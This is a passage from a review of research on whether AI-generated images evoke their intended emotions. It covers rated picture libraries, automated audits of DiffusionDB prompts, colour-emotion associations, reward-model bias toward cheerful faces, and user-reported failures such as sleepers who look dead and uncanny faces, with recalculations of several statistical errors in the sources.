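Chiu and colleagues made their pictures in early 2024 with Stable Diffusion, Adobe Firefly and Leonardo.Ai, a web service whose models build on Stable Diffusion. The unpleasant scenes showed accidents, injuries, violence and disasters, such as a fallen tree trapping an animal. The neutral scenes typically showed a person or an animal outdoors, such as a man asleep under a large tree. The prompts specified which two things to include and which two to leave out, and some also set the mood, for example by asking for grey skies.

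The first outputs often had distorted faces and limbs, and some backgrounds looked too stylised. The team reworded prompts, regenerated parts of pictures, and corrected proportions, positions and colours in Photoshop where necessary. They then cropped every picture to the same size and applied one colour filter to the whole set. They accepted pictures that looked artificial because participants would see each one for only a few seconds.

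Everyone who rated the pictures was a Cantonese speaker aged 18 to 25, recruited through a university in Hong Kong. In Study 1, 65 people rated 160 pictures after completing an experimental task that used them. Familiarity with the pictures might have dulled their reactions, so Study 2 used new raters. It also added 40 pictures, and each of two groups rated half of the 200. Raters in both studies used the nine-point Self-Assessment Manikin.

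| Raters | Pictures | Valence, negative | Valence, neutral | Arousal, negative | Arousal, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (65 people) | 160 | 2.54 | 5.81 | 5.14 | 3.78 |
| Study 2, group 1 (43 people) | 100 | 2.73 | 5.71 | 5.10 | 3.65 |
| Study 2, group 2 (38 people) | 100 | 2.65 | 5.68 | 5.24 | 3.16 |

The three groups gave very similar average ratings, so earlier exposure seems to have had little effect. But some individual pictures did not convey the intended emotion. One "neutral" picture averaged 7.76 for valence, which is clearly pleasant. Chiu and colleagues suspect that people judged the neutral scenes against the many unpleasant ones around them. The content may also have contributed, since a nap under a tree is a fairly pleasant scene.

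It is less certain that the unpleasant pictures made people feel bad. The valence question asked about the picture ("This image is…"), and someone can call a picture of a car accident very negative without being upset by it. Kurdi and colleagues found no significant difference between asking about the image and asking about the viewer's reaction, but their sample was small. The arousal question did ask about the viewer ("My reaction to this image is…"), and the unpleasant pictures scored close to the middle of that scale.

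Most of the negative pictures came from Stable Diffusion and Leonardo.Ai, and most of the neutral ones from Firefly. The negative and neutral pictures may therefore differ in visual style as well as in emotion, even though control over such details was a reason for generating them. The shared colour filter removes only part of that difference.

### The curve between valence and arousal

In databases of photographs, very pleasant and very unpleasant pictures tend to be arousing, and pictures in between tend to be calm. Plotted with valence along the bottom and arousal up the side, the pictures form a U or a boomerang. Chiu and colleagues checked for this shape by comparing a straight line with a quadratic curve,

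$$\text{arousal} = b_0 + b_1 v + b_2 v^2,$$

where $v$ is a picture's average valence. In Study 1, the line accounted for 44% of the variation in arousal between pictures and the curve for 77%. In Study 2, the figures were 48% and 75% for one group, and 55% and 87% for the other. Among the negative pictures, the more unpleasant ones were more arousing, and among the neutral pictures the more pleasant ones were.

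This is reasonable evidence that people respond to generated scenes in the usual pattern, at least on the unpleasant side. The pleasant side is mostly missing because the team generated no positive pictures, and the few they took from the web were there to check that people were paying attention. The upward turn on the right comes from "neutral" pictures that people happened to like. The comparison with photographs is indirect, because the researchers compared their averages with published ones rather than having participants rate a standard set of photographs.

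The curve describes averages, and individual viewers agree much less about arousal than about valence. Chiu and colleagues call their reliability excellent, with values of 0.993 for valence and 0.953 for arousal in Study 1. These values describe the average of all 65 raters. The corresponding reliability of one person's rating is

$$r_1 = \frac{r_k}{k - (k-1)\,r_k},$$

where $r_k$ is the reliability of the average and $k$ is the number of raters. For valence this gives 0.69, so a single rating is a fair guide to how pleasant other people will find a picture. For arousal it gives 0.24. The two groups in Study 2 come out at 0.66 and 0.70 for valence, and 0.25 and 0.39 for arousal. A laboratory can cope with this by recruiting more people, but someone making a picture for one particular reader can't.

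### A misprinted effect size

Chiu and colleagues also report Cohen's d, a standard measure of how far apart two groups are. It divides the difference between the two averages by the pooled standard deviation, which is a typical spread within the groups:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

The article gives an effect size (d) of 0.66 for valence in Study 1 and calls it medium, but 0.66 is the pooled standard deviation. The means are 5.81 and 2.54, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.58, so d should be 3.27 divided by about 0.66, or about 4.9. The same error appears to affect all six values of d in the article. Recalculated, they range from about 4.4 to 4.9 for valence and from 2.1 to 2.6 for arousal.

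The correction makes the result look much stronger. If the ratings follow a bell curve and d is 0.66, a randomly chosen negative picture would have a lower valence than a randomly chosen neutral one about 68% of the time. With a d of 4.9, this would happen almost every time. The reported ranges fit the larger value, since they overlap very little. In Study 1, the most pleasant negative picture averaged 4.36 and the least pleasant neutral one 4.02.

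The averages, the significance tests and the curve are unchanged. The d of 4.9 does not measure how strongly a person reacted, because the standard deviation used here is the spread between pictures after averaging over 65 people, which removes most of the disagreement between viewers. The size of d also depends on the scenes. Pictures of bloody accidents and pictures of people resting should get very different ratings, and a generator could achieve that without being able to distinguish fear from sadness.

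### A library for twelve emotions

Behnke and colleagues tried to separate individual emotions. Their Library of AI-Generated Affective Images (LAI-GAI) has twelve categories: amusement, awe, anger, attachment love, craving, disgust, excitement, fear, joy, nurturant love, sadness and neutral. They left out surprise because they doubted that a still picture could evoke it.

The researchers began with 284 pictures from existing databases that had produced strong reactions in earlier studies, plus 78 neutral ones. ChatGPT wrote descriptions of these pictures, which the team used as prompts in Midjourney and the image service Freepik to generate 310 pictures. They generated another 136 from their own ideas, which ChatGPT also turned into prompts. They corrected hands and faces by regenerating parts of a picture, and removed oddities such as a second medal around a winner's neck. From the 446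 pictures, they chose the 20 in each category that looked best and fitted the definition of the emotion, 240 in all.

The preprint *Using AI to Generate Affective Images* described a library of 480 pictures. The team later added versions of scenes with the culture, sex or age of the people changed, so the published library has 847. Nowicki and colleagues used the 480-picture version, with 50 to 70 human raters per picture.

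Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and took part in English. They read definitions of the emotions, saw each picture for four seconds, and then rated how strongly they felt each of the twelve emotions on a scale from 1 to 7. Nobody told them which emotion the picture was meant to evoke. Rating every emotion separately let people report mixed feelings, which they could not have done if they had to choose only one.

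The intended emotion received the highest average rating for 544 of the 847 generated pictures (64%) and 52 of the 96 photographs and other pictures from existing databases (54%). This is weak evidence that generated pictures convey the intended emotion better, because the database set is small and many of the generated pictures are versions of the same scene, so their results are not independent.

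In a closer comparison, Study 1 had 589 people rate database pictures and counterparts generated from descriptions of them. The generated pictures scored 0.06 points higher on the intended emotion, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.28. To judge whether such a difference matters, Behnke and colleagues also had people compare pictures side by side. When people said that one picture evoked a little more or less of an emotion than the other, their earlier ratings of the two differed by 0.32 points on average. Every value in the interval is smaller than that in either direction, so the claim that the two kinds of picture are about equally effective holds up well on average.

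Ratings varied somewhat between emotions. The table gives the mean rating of each intended emotion in Study 1. The last column, from Nowicki and colleagues, gives the number of pictures, out of 480 in the earlier version, for which each emotion received the highest rating. About 40 pictures were meant to convey each emotion.

| Emotion | Generated | Existing databases | Pictures where it was rated highest |
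|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 5.08 | 4.53 | 25 |
| Anger | 4.80 | 5.06 | 14 |
| Attachment love | 3.73 | 3.52 | 8 |
| Awe | 4.97 | 4.59 | 30 |
| Craving | 5.38 | 5.13 | 40 |
| Disgust | 5.10 | 5.39 | 35 |
| Excitement | 4.12 | 4.14 | 20 |
| Fear | 4.76 | 4.66 | 42 |
| Joy | 4.78 | 4.55 | 150 |
| Neutral | 4.63 | 4.61 | 42 |
| Nurturant love | 4.70 | 4.39 | 14 |
| Sadness | 4.96 | 5.17 | 60 |

The generated pictures were better at evoking amusement and awe, and worse at evoking anger, disgust and sadness. Behnke and colleagues attribute the deficits to safety filters, which blocked some extreme pictures and, in early attempts, even street fights. This is plausible, since they later got strong disgust pictures from less restrictive models. The deficits were small, at 0.20 to 0.28 points, which is less than the difference people noticed for those emotions. The gain for amusement, 0.55 points,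 was large enough to notice. There were only about eight pairs of pictures per emotion on average, so another set of scenes could change these results.

The generated anger pictures made people angry, with an average rating of 4.80 out of 7, well above the figure for excitement. But they often evoked as much sadness, fear or disgust as anger. Anger was the strongest emotion for 14 pictures, and even if all 14 were meant to evoke anger, the success rate would be about 35%. Behnke and colleagues argue that this isn't a failure of the pictures, because unpleasant emotions naturally occur together. That seems fair for a study of negative feelings in general, but a psychologist who wants to compare angry people with sad people would still have trouble using the pictures.

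Joy dominated the pleasant emotions. It received the highest rating for 150 pictures, at least 110 of which were probably meant to evoke something else. Raters saw joy defined as a feeling brought about by good fortune and well-being, which would suit a picture of a couple embracing or a parent holding a baby. Behnke's data card for the library describes a picture of a pet doing something funny, made to evoke amusement, that averaged 5.21 for amusement and 5.04 for joy among about 70 raters. It counts as a success, but the margin is so narrow that a new group of viewers could easily reverse the order.

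Arousal was again the weakest measurement. The correlation between the ratings of one half of the raters and those of the other half was 0.69 for "aroused" and at least 0.86 for each of the other 17 scales. The generated pictures in Study 1 averaged only 2.29 out of 7 on the "aroused" scale. This may be partly because many people take "aroused" to mean sexually aroused, even after reading a definition.

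### How choosing pictures raises the score

Both teams rejected and repaired pictures before anyone rated them, which makes their results hard to compare with scores for first outputs. A small calculation shows how much choosing alone can do. Suppose a generator evokes the intended emotion with 40% of its outputs, close to the best rate for evoked anger in the EmoGenie study. If a researcher makes $n$ pictures and can always recognise a successful one, the chance of ending up with a success is

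$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^n.$$

If each picture independently has a 40% chance of conveying the intended emotion, the chance that at least one of four does is $1 - 0.6^4$, or 87%. Counting any success among the four more than doubles the apparent success rate without improving the generator.

Real researchers misjudge some pictures. One might keep generating until a picture seems right, accepting 80% of the pictures that would succeed with viewers and 20% of those that would fail. If 40 of 100 outputs would succeed, this researcher would accept 32 of them and 12 of the other 60. Of the 44 accepted pictures, 73% would succeed.

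Making more pictures from the same prompt helps less if the prompt is at fault. If half the prompts succeed 80% of the time and the other half never do, first outputs succeed 40% of the time. Choosing the best of four raises this only to about 50%, because changing the random seed doesn't help when the scene itself doesn't evoke the emotion. Rewriting the bad prompts could raise the success rate much further. Chiu and colleagues rewrote theirs, and Behnke and colleagues built most of theirs from pictures that had already moved people, so in effect they had chosen many of their scenes before generating anything.

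LAI-GAI's 64% is a rather modest result given all this help. It falls within the range of 59% to 77% that Xing and colleagues found for first outputs meant to evoke an emotion. The results are not directly comparable, since LAI-GAI has twelve categories, several of them similar, and Xing and colleagues used eight. But a team of emotion researchers had judged that the original pictures fitted the intended emotion, and viewers' ratings across the library still did not match the intended emotion for about one picture in three.

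The researchers also knew what emotion each picture was supposed to evoke, which may have influenced them, just as the captions may have influenced the raters in the study by Lomas and colleagues. The same knowledge may influence someone who generates four pictures at home and picks the saddest.

This doesn't make the comparison with existing databases unfair, because people selected those pictures too. If anything, the 54% may understate how well photographs can evoke a specific emotion, because Behnke and colleagues picked them for strong reactions, which need not be specific.

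Researchers could measure the effect of selection in LAI-GAI directly, because Behnke and colleagues have published the pictures they rejected as well as the ones they used. If new participants rated the roughly 200 rejected pictures under the same procedure, the difference in success rates between the two sets would show how much the final selection contributed, though not the effect of the earlier repairs and rewritten prompts.

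## Automated audits of generated pictures

In most of the studies above, researchers wrote the prompts and people judged the pictures. Mehta and Buntain instead used software to label the emotion in prompts that ordinary users had typed and in the pictures those users received. An audit like this can cover thousands of pictures cheaply, and its prompts are closer to everyday use. But it compares one program's label for a prompt with another program's label for a picture, without asking the person who wrote the prompt what they wanted or a viewer what they feel.

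### Ten thousand prompts from a chat server

The prompts come from a public collection that Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) introduced in *DiffusionDB*. They downloaded messages from the official Stable Diffusion chat server, where users typed prompts and a bot returned pictures from Stable Diffusion v1. DiffusionDB holds 14 million pictures and 1.8 million different prompts, almost all in English. One user asked for "baby yoda in a loading screen for grand theft auto 5", followed by style terms such as "highly detailed" and "concept art".

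Mehta and Buntain's audit had five steps:

1. They took 10,000 pairs of prompts and pictures from DiffusionDB.
2. A text classifier assigned an emotion to each prompt.
3. An image classifier trained on EmoSet assigned an emotion to each picture.
4. They converted both sets of labels to the same six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise.
5. For each emotion, they counted how often the label of the picture matched the label of the prompt.

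The researchers compared three ways of labelling pictures by emotion. They trained a classifier on pictures that already had emotion labels, asked a vision-language model (a system that takes pictures and text as input) to label pictures without extra training, and used software to caption each picture and then classify the caption. They chose the trained classifier for the audit.

The results take the form of two rates for each emotion. For fear, the true-positive rate is the share of fear prompts that produced fear pictures, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other prompts that did:

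$$\text{TPR} = P(\text{fear picture} \mid \text{fear prompt}), \qquad \text{FPR} = P(\text{fear picture} \mid \text{other prompt}).$$

Stable Diffusion v1 produced pictures that the classifier labelled as fear for about 60% of the fear prompts and about 40% of the others. Asking for fear therefore made that label only about one and a half times as likely. A generator that always followed the prompt would have rates of 100% and 0%, and one that ignored the prompt would have two equal rates. With six labels, an even spread would put about 17% of pictures under fear, so 40% is high for prompts that did not ask for it.

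The correlation between the emotion of a prompt and the emotion of its picture averaged 0.03, which is close to no relationship at all. Random labelling errors weaken a correlation, but they would have to be enormous to explain a value this low. If errors are random, the observed correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_{\text{text}}\,\rho_{\text{image}}},$$

where each $\rho$ is the reliability of one classifier, from 0 to 1. If both reliabilities were only 0.5, the true correlation would still be just 0.06. A more likely reason is that many prompts give a picture no emotion to follow. The request for Baby Yoda is an example, since it's hard to say what a picture of a loading screen should make anyone feel.

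### A misread error rate

Mehta and Buntain define the false-positive rate correctly, but when they interpret their results they treat it as the share of fear pictures that came from prompts without fear. These are different quantities. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 prompts express fear and 900 don't, and apply the rates of 60% and 40%:

| | Fear pictures | Other pictures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear prompts | 60 | 40 | 100 |
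| Other prompts | 360 | 540 | 900 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

Of the 420 fear pictures, 360 came from prompts without fear, which is 86% and not 40%. In general, if $p$ is the share of prompts that express fear, the share of fear pictures that come from other prompts is

$$\frac{\text{FPR}\,(1-p)}{\text{FPR}\,(1-p) + \text{TPR}\,p}.$$

With these two rates, the formula gives 40% only if exactly half of the prompts express fear.

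The corrected figure sounds more alarming but is less informative about the generator, because it would rise to 97% if only 2% of the prompts expressed fear, even if the generator behaved as before. For someone who wants a cheerful or neutral picture, the false-positive rate is more useful because it estimates how often such a request will go wrong in this way.

The table also helps to reconcile the 60% and 40% with the very low correlation, because a gap of 20 percentage points produces only a weak correlation if fear prompts are rare. In this example, the correlation between the yes-or-no labels for fear would be about 0.12.

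### Other generators

Mehta and Buntain (2024) released the first version of their paper in November 2024 under the title *Emotional Images*. The current version, whose title refers to fear, adds Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. The same ordering of emotions recurs in both added models. The abstract also mentions Google's Gemini, but the paper contains no Gemini pictures or results, so the fear finding covers three generators.

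The result for GPT-Image-1.5 is the least reliable of these, because only 1,642 of the 3,000 prompts produced a picture. If the service mainly refused violent or frightening requests, the remaining pictures come from an unusually mild set of prompts. For example, if the classifier labeled 40% of the returned pictures as fearful, the rate for all 3,000 prompts could be anywhere from 22% to 67%, depending on how it would have labeled the missing ones.

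The agreement between generators could come from what the audits have in common, such as the image classifier and the style of the prompts, as easily as from the bias in training data that Mehta and Buntain suspect, because OpenAI and Stability AI presumably trained their models on different collections.

### Prompts that imply fear without mentioning it

DiffusionDB is a poor sample of what people in general want from pictures. Wang and colleagues found that one of the most common phrases in its prompts was "greg rutkowski", the name of a Polish illustrator known for dragons, battles and stormy skies. A prompt for a knight in a forest, in Rutkowski's style, contains no word for fear, yet a picture that follows it well may be dark and menacing. The audit would count that picture as a false positive, though the user probably got what they wanted.

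Other research on prompts supports this explanation. *Patterns of Creativity* (2024) compares DiffusionDB with another collection, Civiverse, and finds that DiffusionDB leans more towards famous artists, painting styles, character design and portraits. *No Longer Trending on Artstation* (McCormack, Llano and colleagues, 2024) analyses more than 3 million prompts and finds fantasy art among the popular topics, but also colouring books and Christmas cards, which should rarely frighten anyone. Gloomy fantasy could account for the 40% only if it made up a large share of the prompts in DiffusionDB, and no one has measured that share.

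The text classifier could add to the problem, because such classifiers usually learn from sentences in which people express their feelings, while many image prompts list objects and styles. One DiffusionDB prompt asks for a "poignant" black-and-white photograph of an old couple smiling at each other, and ends with "nostalgia, love". A person can tell roughly what mood the user wanted, but none of the six labels fits it. If the classifier also misses implied fear, as in a prompt for an abandoned hospital, it will put some frightening requests in the wrong row of the table above.

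### Errors in labelling the pictures

EmoSet has no "neutral" label, so the image classifier must assign an emotion to every picture, even one of a plain chair or an expressionless face. If it tends to label unclear pictures as fear, the false-positive rate will be high whatever the generator produces. Mehta and Buntain list the missing label as a limitation. They also tested the classifier on Emotion6 and on pictures of random noise. The noise test can reveal whether the classifier favours one label for pictures with no content, but an odd-looking digital painting is very different from both noise and the photographs in Emotion6.

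The conversion of EmoSet's labels, which turned three of them into "joy" and awe into "surprise", could easily lower the correlation between prompts and pictures. If a user asks for a joyful mountain sunrise and the picture looks awe-inspiring, the audit records joy for the prompt and surprise for the picture. The conversion explains the 40% much less well, because fear kept its own label. A classifier that picked among EmoSet's eight labels at random would produce joy three times as often as fear.

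Ordinary classification errors could matter a great deal. Suppose the classifier recognises 80% of the pictures that really frighten people, but also labels 30% of the rest as fear. If 60% of the pictures from fear prompts and 20% of the pictures from other prompts were truly frightening, the audit would report

$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.60 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.40,$$

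which match the published figures. In that case, the true false-positive rate would be half the reported one. The 80% and 30% are invented, and the real values for generated art are unknown. Still, the example shows that the audit can't establish the size of a fear bias unless people label a sample of the same pictures.

The ratings that Xing and colleagues collected give some reason to doubt that generators have a strong bias towards fear. Even the least successful of the eight models they tested evoked contentment with 88% of the pictures meant to do so, and a strong bias should have made that figure lower. The prompts described cosy scenes in detail, however, so the result doesn't rule out a bias when the prompt leaves the mood open.

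### The colours that models attach to emotion words

Colour is one possible source of error for both generators and classifiers. *Text-to-image models reveal specific color-emotion associations* (2025) examines the generator's side with a variant of SDXL. Prompts either paired an emotion word with one of ten concrete or ten abstract subjects, as in "scared tree", or used the emotion word alone. The model made four pictures for each prompt.

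The measurements use CIELAB, a standard system for describing colours in which equal distances are meant to look about equally large. It has three axes: lightness ($L^*$), green to red ($a^*$) and blue to yellow ($b^*$). The study also calculates chroma, or colourfulness:

$$C^* = \sqrt{(a^*)^2 + (b^*)^2}.$$

A grey picture has a chroma of zero however light or dark it is.

One experiment used adjectives for Ekman's six emotions to generate 504 pictures. The fearful pictures were the darkest and the happy ones the lightest. Sad pictures had the least colour, followed by fearful ones. Angry and disgusted pictures were redder than fearful, happy or sad ones. The pictures did not clearly show the popular link between sadness and blue, though sad pictures were low in yellow.

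The other experiment used eight words, one for each combination of high or low valence, arousal and dominance, and produced 672 pictures. Unpleasant, high-arousal words gave the darkest pictures. High-arousal words gave redder and more colourful pictures than calm words, but only if they were also high in dominance. The difference in redness had a Cohen's d of 1.04. If redness follows a bell curve, the more arousing word would give the redder of two pictures of the same subject about 77% of the time. The effect of dominance fits the contrast between angry and fearful pictures, since dominance separates anger from fear.

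These differences are clear, but they come from only one model. The study included no human raters, so it does not show whether people found the darker pictures frightening. The model also added faces to many pictures to convey the emotion, and the faces add colours of their own. Repeating the analysis without those pictures would show how much the faces affect the results.

Classifiers may rely on the same associations. *Decoding Emotions in Abstract Art* (2024) reports that CLIP followed conventional links between colours and emotions more closely than human annotators did. Mehta and Buntain used a different classifier, but if it has a similar tendency, it might label a dark fantasy castle as fear even when people find the castle merely impressive.

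### How much colour affects people

Colour alone seems to determine little of what people feel when they look at a picture. In *Global Image Properties Predict Ratings of Affective Pictures*, Redies, Grebenkina and colleagues (2020) tested 13 measurements taken without identifying what a picture shows, including average colour, symmetry and edge density, on five affective picture databases, among them IAPS, NAPS and OASIS. Together, the measurements accounted for between 2% and 20% of the variation in ratings, so colour alone can account for no more than that in the same kind of analysis. Even some of that may reflect content, because a photographer may choose a grey day for a sad scene.

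Removing colour from a picture is a more direct test. For their *Open biological negative image set*, Shirai and Watanabe (2022) showed 200 cut-out pictures, such as snakes, cockroaches, cats and flowers, to 210 people recruited through a Japanese website. One group saw them in colour and the other in greyscale. Average valence on a nine-point scale was 4.40 in colour and 4.32 in greyscale. The researchers also classified the pictures by whether people mostly called them disgusting, fearful or neither, and 194 of the 200 fell into the same category in both versions.

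Greyscale pictures keep their light and dark areas, so this result does not rule out an effect of lightness. *Validation of the open biological negative image set for a Portuguese population* found a correlation of about 0.50 between the brightness of these pictures and their valence. That corresponds to a quarter of the variation, more than Redies and colleagues found for all 13 measurements. But cockroaches are darker than most flowers, and people would probably dislike them at any brightness. Showing the same cockroach at several levels of brightness would separate the effect of brightness from that of the subject.

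The same manipulation would be an easy way to check an audit. Researchers could brighten the pictures from DiffusionDB, run the classifier again, and show both versions to people. If most of the classifier's fear labels disappeared while people's answers hardly changed, the original labels would have depended too much on darkness.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A larger experiment could test the other explanations together. Researchers would choose several hundred DiffusionDB prompts that people agree do not ask for fear, and obtain three pictures for each: one generated from the full prompt, one generated from the prompt without artists' names and style terms, and one human-made picture with a similar caption from Stable Diffusion's training data. People and the classifier would then label all the pictures, and half the people would have "neutral" as an option.

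If people saw fear much less often than the classifier did, classification errors would explain much of the 40%. A large drop among the people who could answer "neutral" would suggest that the lack of a "neutral" label had raised the figure. If the fear largely disappeared when the style terms were removed from the prompts, the users had effectively asked for it. If people found the generated pictures more frightening than human-made ones with similar captions, the generator would be adding fear, perhaps through distorted faces. If they found both equally frightening, the generator would be reproducing what it learned. Finding out whether the training data contain too much fear overall would require labelling a random sample of them.

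### A test that found too much cheerfulness

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a finding that they call the opposite of Mehta and Buntain's. They studied the effect of tuning generators to earn higher scores from reward models, which are programs that rate pictures by what people tend to like. If a reward model gives smiling faces higher scores, the tuned generator may produce them even when the prompt asks for something else.

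To test generators, they wrote 30 neutral prompts and inserted a word for happiness, sadness, fear or anger into each. They cropped each picture to the face and used BLIP, a program that rates how well a picture matches a text, to score whether the face showed the requested emotion. The table gives the average scores for four of the six models. DanceFlux is a version of the open model Flux Dev that its developers tuned heavily for general appeal. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large was an untuned comparison.

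| Model | Happy | Angry | Fearful | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanceFlux | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Flux Dev | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Comparing models within a column is safer than comparing emotions within a row, because BLIP may give some emotions higher scores regardless of the model. DanceFlux matches Google's model on happy faces but falls far behind it on the three unpleasant emotions. It does better than Flux Dev on happiness and worse on the other three. The exact scores are uncertain because there were only 30 prompts per emotion and no human raters, but the pattern is what one would expect if the tuning favoured cheerful faces.

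Guo and colleagues tested the reward models separately. They generated happy pictures and edited them to show anger, fear or sadness while trying to keep everything else the same. Each reward model then scored a happy picture and an edited one against a prompt for the unpleasant emotion. HPSv3 gave the edited picture the higher score only 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness, where guessing would give 50%. BLIP, which was not trained on human preferences, did so 96%, 79% and 95% of the time, so the prompts were evidently clear enough for a program to follow.

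DanceFlux's developers guided it with CLIP and HPSv2.1, an earlier model than HPSv3. In the test of edited faces, the model that Guo and colleagues list as HPSv2 chose correctly 70% of the time for anger, 64% for fear and 88% for sadness. It was less accurate than BLIP but much less biased than HPSv3, so the link between a reward model's preferences and DanceFlux's cheerful faces is less direct than the HPSv3 figures suggest.

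This finding and Mehta and Buntain's could both be true. Guo and colleagues measured whether a face shows an unpleasant emotion that the prompt requests, whereas Mehta and Buntain's 40% concerns fear that a whole picture might evoke when the prompt doesn't request it. Given a prompt for a terrified knight, a generator could fail in both ways by drawing a knight with a calm face in a menacing forest. Running the same prompts through Flux Dev and DanceFlux, and asking people what emotions the pictures express and evoke, would show whether tuning for appeal reduces unwanted fear as well as requested fear.

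## User reports of sleep read as death, uncanny faces and other failures

If someone asks for a sleeping child and the child in the image looks dead, an audit using EmoSet's eight emotions might record sadness without identifying the problem. A person describing the image in their own words could say that the child looks dead.

User reports can show that a failure happens and how it feels, but not how common it is, because people rarely write about pictures that turned out fine. If one in 500 pictures of a sleeping person made the person look dead, a million such pictures would include 2,000 bad ones, enough for a long and alarming collection of examples even though 99.8% were fine.

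### Sleep that looks like death

The claim that image generators tend to make sleeping people look dead currently rests on anecdote at best. There seems to be no published case that starts from a plain request for a sleeping person and reports the prompt, the model, the image and what viewers said about it.

The nearest documented case comes from research on safety ratings. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 prompts and their pictures from Adversarial Nibbler, a collection of prompts designed to make generators produce harmful pictures. They asked 637 people to judge how harmful the pictures were and why, with the prompts in view. Each picture had about 32 raters on average, and 28 people marked the picture for "Red paint over man sleeping" as violent. One rater described "a man covered in blood", another pointed out that the prompt mentioned paint, and a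 third thought that people who hadn't read the prompt would see bloodstains.

None of the published comments calls the man dead, and the model added the paint as the prompt asked. The collection consists of attempts to get harmful pictures, so the prompt's author may have used innocent wording while wanting the paint to pass for blood. In that case, the viewers saw what the author intended.

There is also some evidence that a generated sleeper can look asleep rather than dead. Chiu and colleagues used a picture of a man sleeping under a large tree as a neutral scene. No neutral picture in their two studies had an average valence below 3.61 out of 9, while the unpleasant pictures averaged about 2.6. If most viewers had thought the man was dead, his picture would probably have scored below 3.61. But the team had reworked and edited its pictures, and a few viewers could have seen a dead man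 without changing the average much.

The confusion is plausible because sleep and death look alike. In both, the eyes are closed, the face is slack and the body usually lies flat. In person, people tell the two apart mainly by breathing, warmth and the response to a touch or a voice, none of which a still picture can show. Viewers have to rely on weaker clues, such as skin colour, the position of the limbs and the state of the bedding.

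A generator could easily get these clues wrong while following the prompt. Moonlight suits a bedroom at night, but it can turn skin grey or blue. A request for a sad mood could have a similar effect, since the Stable Diffusion XL variant in the colour study gave its sad pictures the least colour. A body on its back with folded hands also looks laid out for a funeral, whereas people often sleep on their side with a hand under the pillow. A model that tends to produce tidy, symmetrical compositions might show the funeral pose more often than real sleepers adopt it, though nobody seems to have measured this.

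Captions may add to the problem, because people also describe the dead as "peaceful", "at rest" or "sleeping". If a model has learned from such captions, a prompt for "peaceful sleep" could produce a picture that looks slightly more like a deathbed. A picture of sleep and a picture of death might differ little by any measure, but viewers would feel contentment at the first and grief or fear at the second.

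### A test with many sleepers

Researchers could test this with a small experiment. They would write a plain prompt, such as "a man asleep in bed", and a second version that adds a flushed cheek, an arm round the pillow and a rumpled blanket as signs of life. They would then add cold blue light to a copy of each, generate 100 pictures from each of the four prompts using different seeds, and keep every picture. If cold light made viewers see death only when the signs of life were missing, users could avoid the problem by adding a few words about them to the prompt.

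A study should first ask viewers an open question, such as "What is happening in this picture?", and only then ask about feelings. Asking whether the man looks dead would suggest the idea to them. Each viewer should see only one or two sleepers, mixed in with unrelated pictures, because someone who has just seen an apparent corpse may look for another. Photographs of real sleepers would provide a baseline, since people may sometimes misread those too.

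Suppose 5% of the answers mention death. Everyone may have seen death in the same five pictures out of 100, or one viewer in twenty may have seen it in every picture. A user can solve the first problem by generating another picture, but not the second, which depends on who is looking. About ten answers per picture would usually be enough to tell the two apart.

A test that finds no failures would still leave some room for them. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ pictures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit of

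$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of 100 pictures fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Ruling out a rate of one in 500 would take about 1,500 pictures with no failures. Generating that many is easy, but having people view them all would take a lot of work.

### Why a nearly human face can be unsettling

A waxy, motionless face can also disturb people who have no doubt that the person is alive. People usually call this the uncanny valley, after a hypothesis that the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. According to Mori, people like robots more as they look more human, until the robots look almost human. Liking then drops sharply, which is the "valley", and recovers only when a robot is nearly indistinguishable from a person.

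Ramaswamy and Chockler's *Harnessing Quantitative Creativity to Explore the Uncanny Valley of Synthetic Faces* mentions two competing explanations for the dip. A face may combine very realistic features with inhuman ones, or viewers may be unable to tell quickly whether it is real. The paper cites a 2016 experiment by MacDorman and Chattopadhyay for both. According to the title of that study, inconsistent realism increased the effect and uncertainty about the category did not. If that is right, a cartoon face should bother people less than a photographic face with painted eyes, and improving a generator unevenly could make its faces more unsettling, for example if the skin becomes lifelike before the eyes do.

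In the safety ratings, raters called distorted faces "scary" and objected to misplaced body parts, merged bodies and a mouth that was far too wide. One said that a distorted face was "indicative of pain". Another said that the man in a different picture "just has a bit of a distorted face" and judged the picture harmless. A drawing error seems to change the emotion viewers see in a picture mainly when they take the error as part of the story.

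This would explain how a small defect can reverse the mood of a picture that otherwise fits its prompt. In a picture of a child's birthday party with balloons, cake and smiling guests, a viewer may read one smile that stretches too far across the face as a threat, and then the balloons look sinister too. A much larger error in the tablecloth probably wouldn't change the mood. Poor quality alone doesn't reverse the mood either, since viewers in the EmoGenie study could often read the intended emotion in a badly made face.

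Wang and colleagues counted 233 mentions of fear in the comments and 62 of sadness. Nearly half of the fear mentions concerned violent pictures, but the next largest group concerned pictures that raters had marked as not harmful. These counts don't show how often ordinary pictures cause fear or sadness, because the prompts were chosen to cause trouble. The comments also overrepresent some raters. A third wrote none, while 90 people (14%) wrote more than 20 each, supplying at least 35% of the total.

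### Strange pictures and typical ones

In *How do people experience the images created by generative artificial intelligence?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and colleagues interviewed 20 Italians for around two hours each about 20 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Fifteen had never used an image generator. The prompts consisted of "Representation of" followed by a word such as anger, nostalgia, love, laziness, microscope or lake. The researchers first asked, without mentioning AI, what each picture represented. They then revealed the prompts and showed maps of the areas that had mattered most when the model drew each subject.

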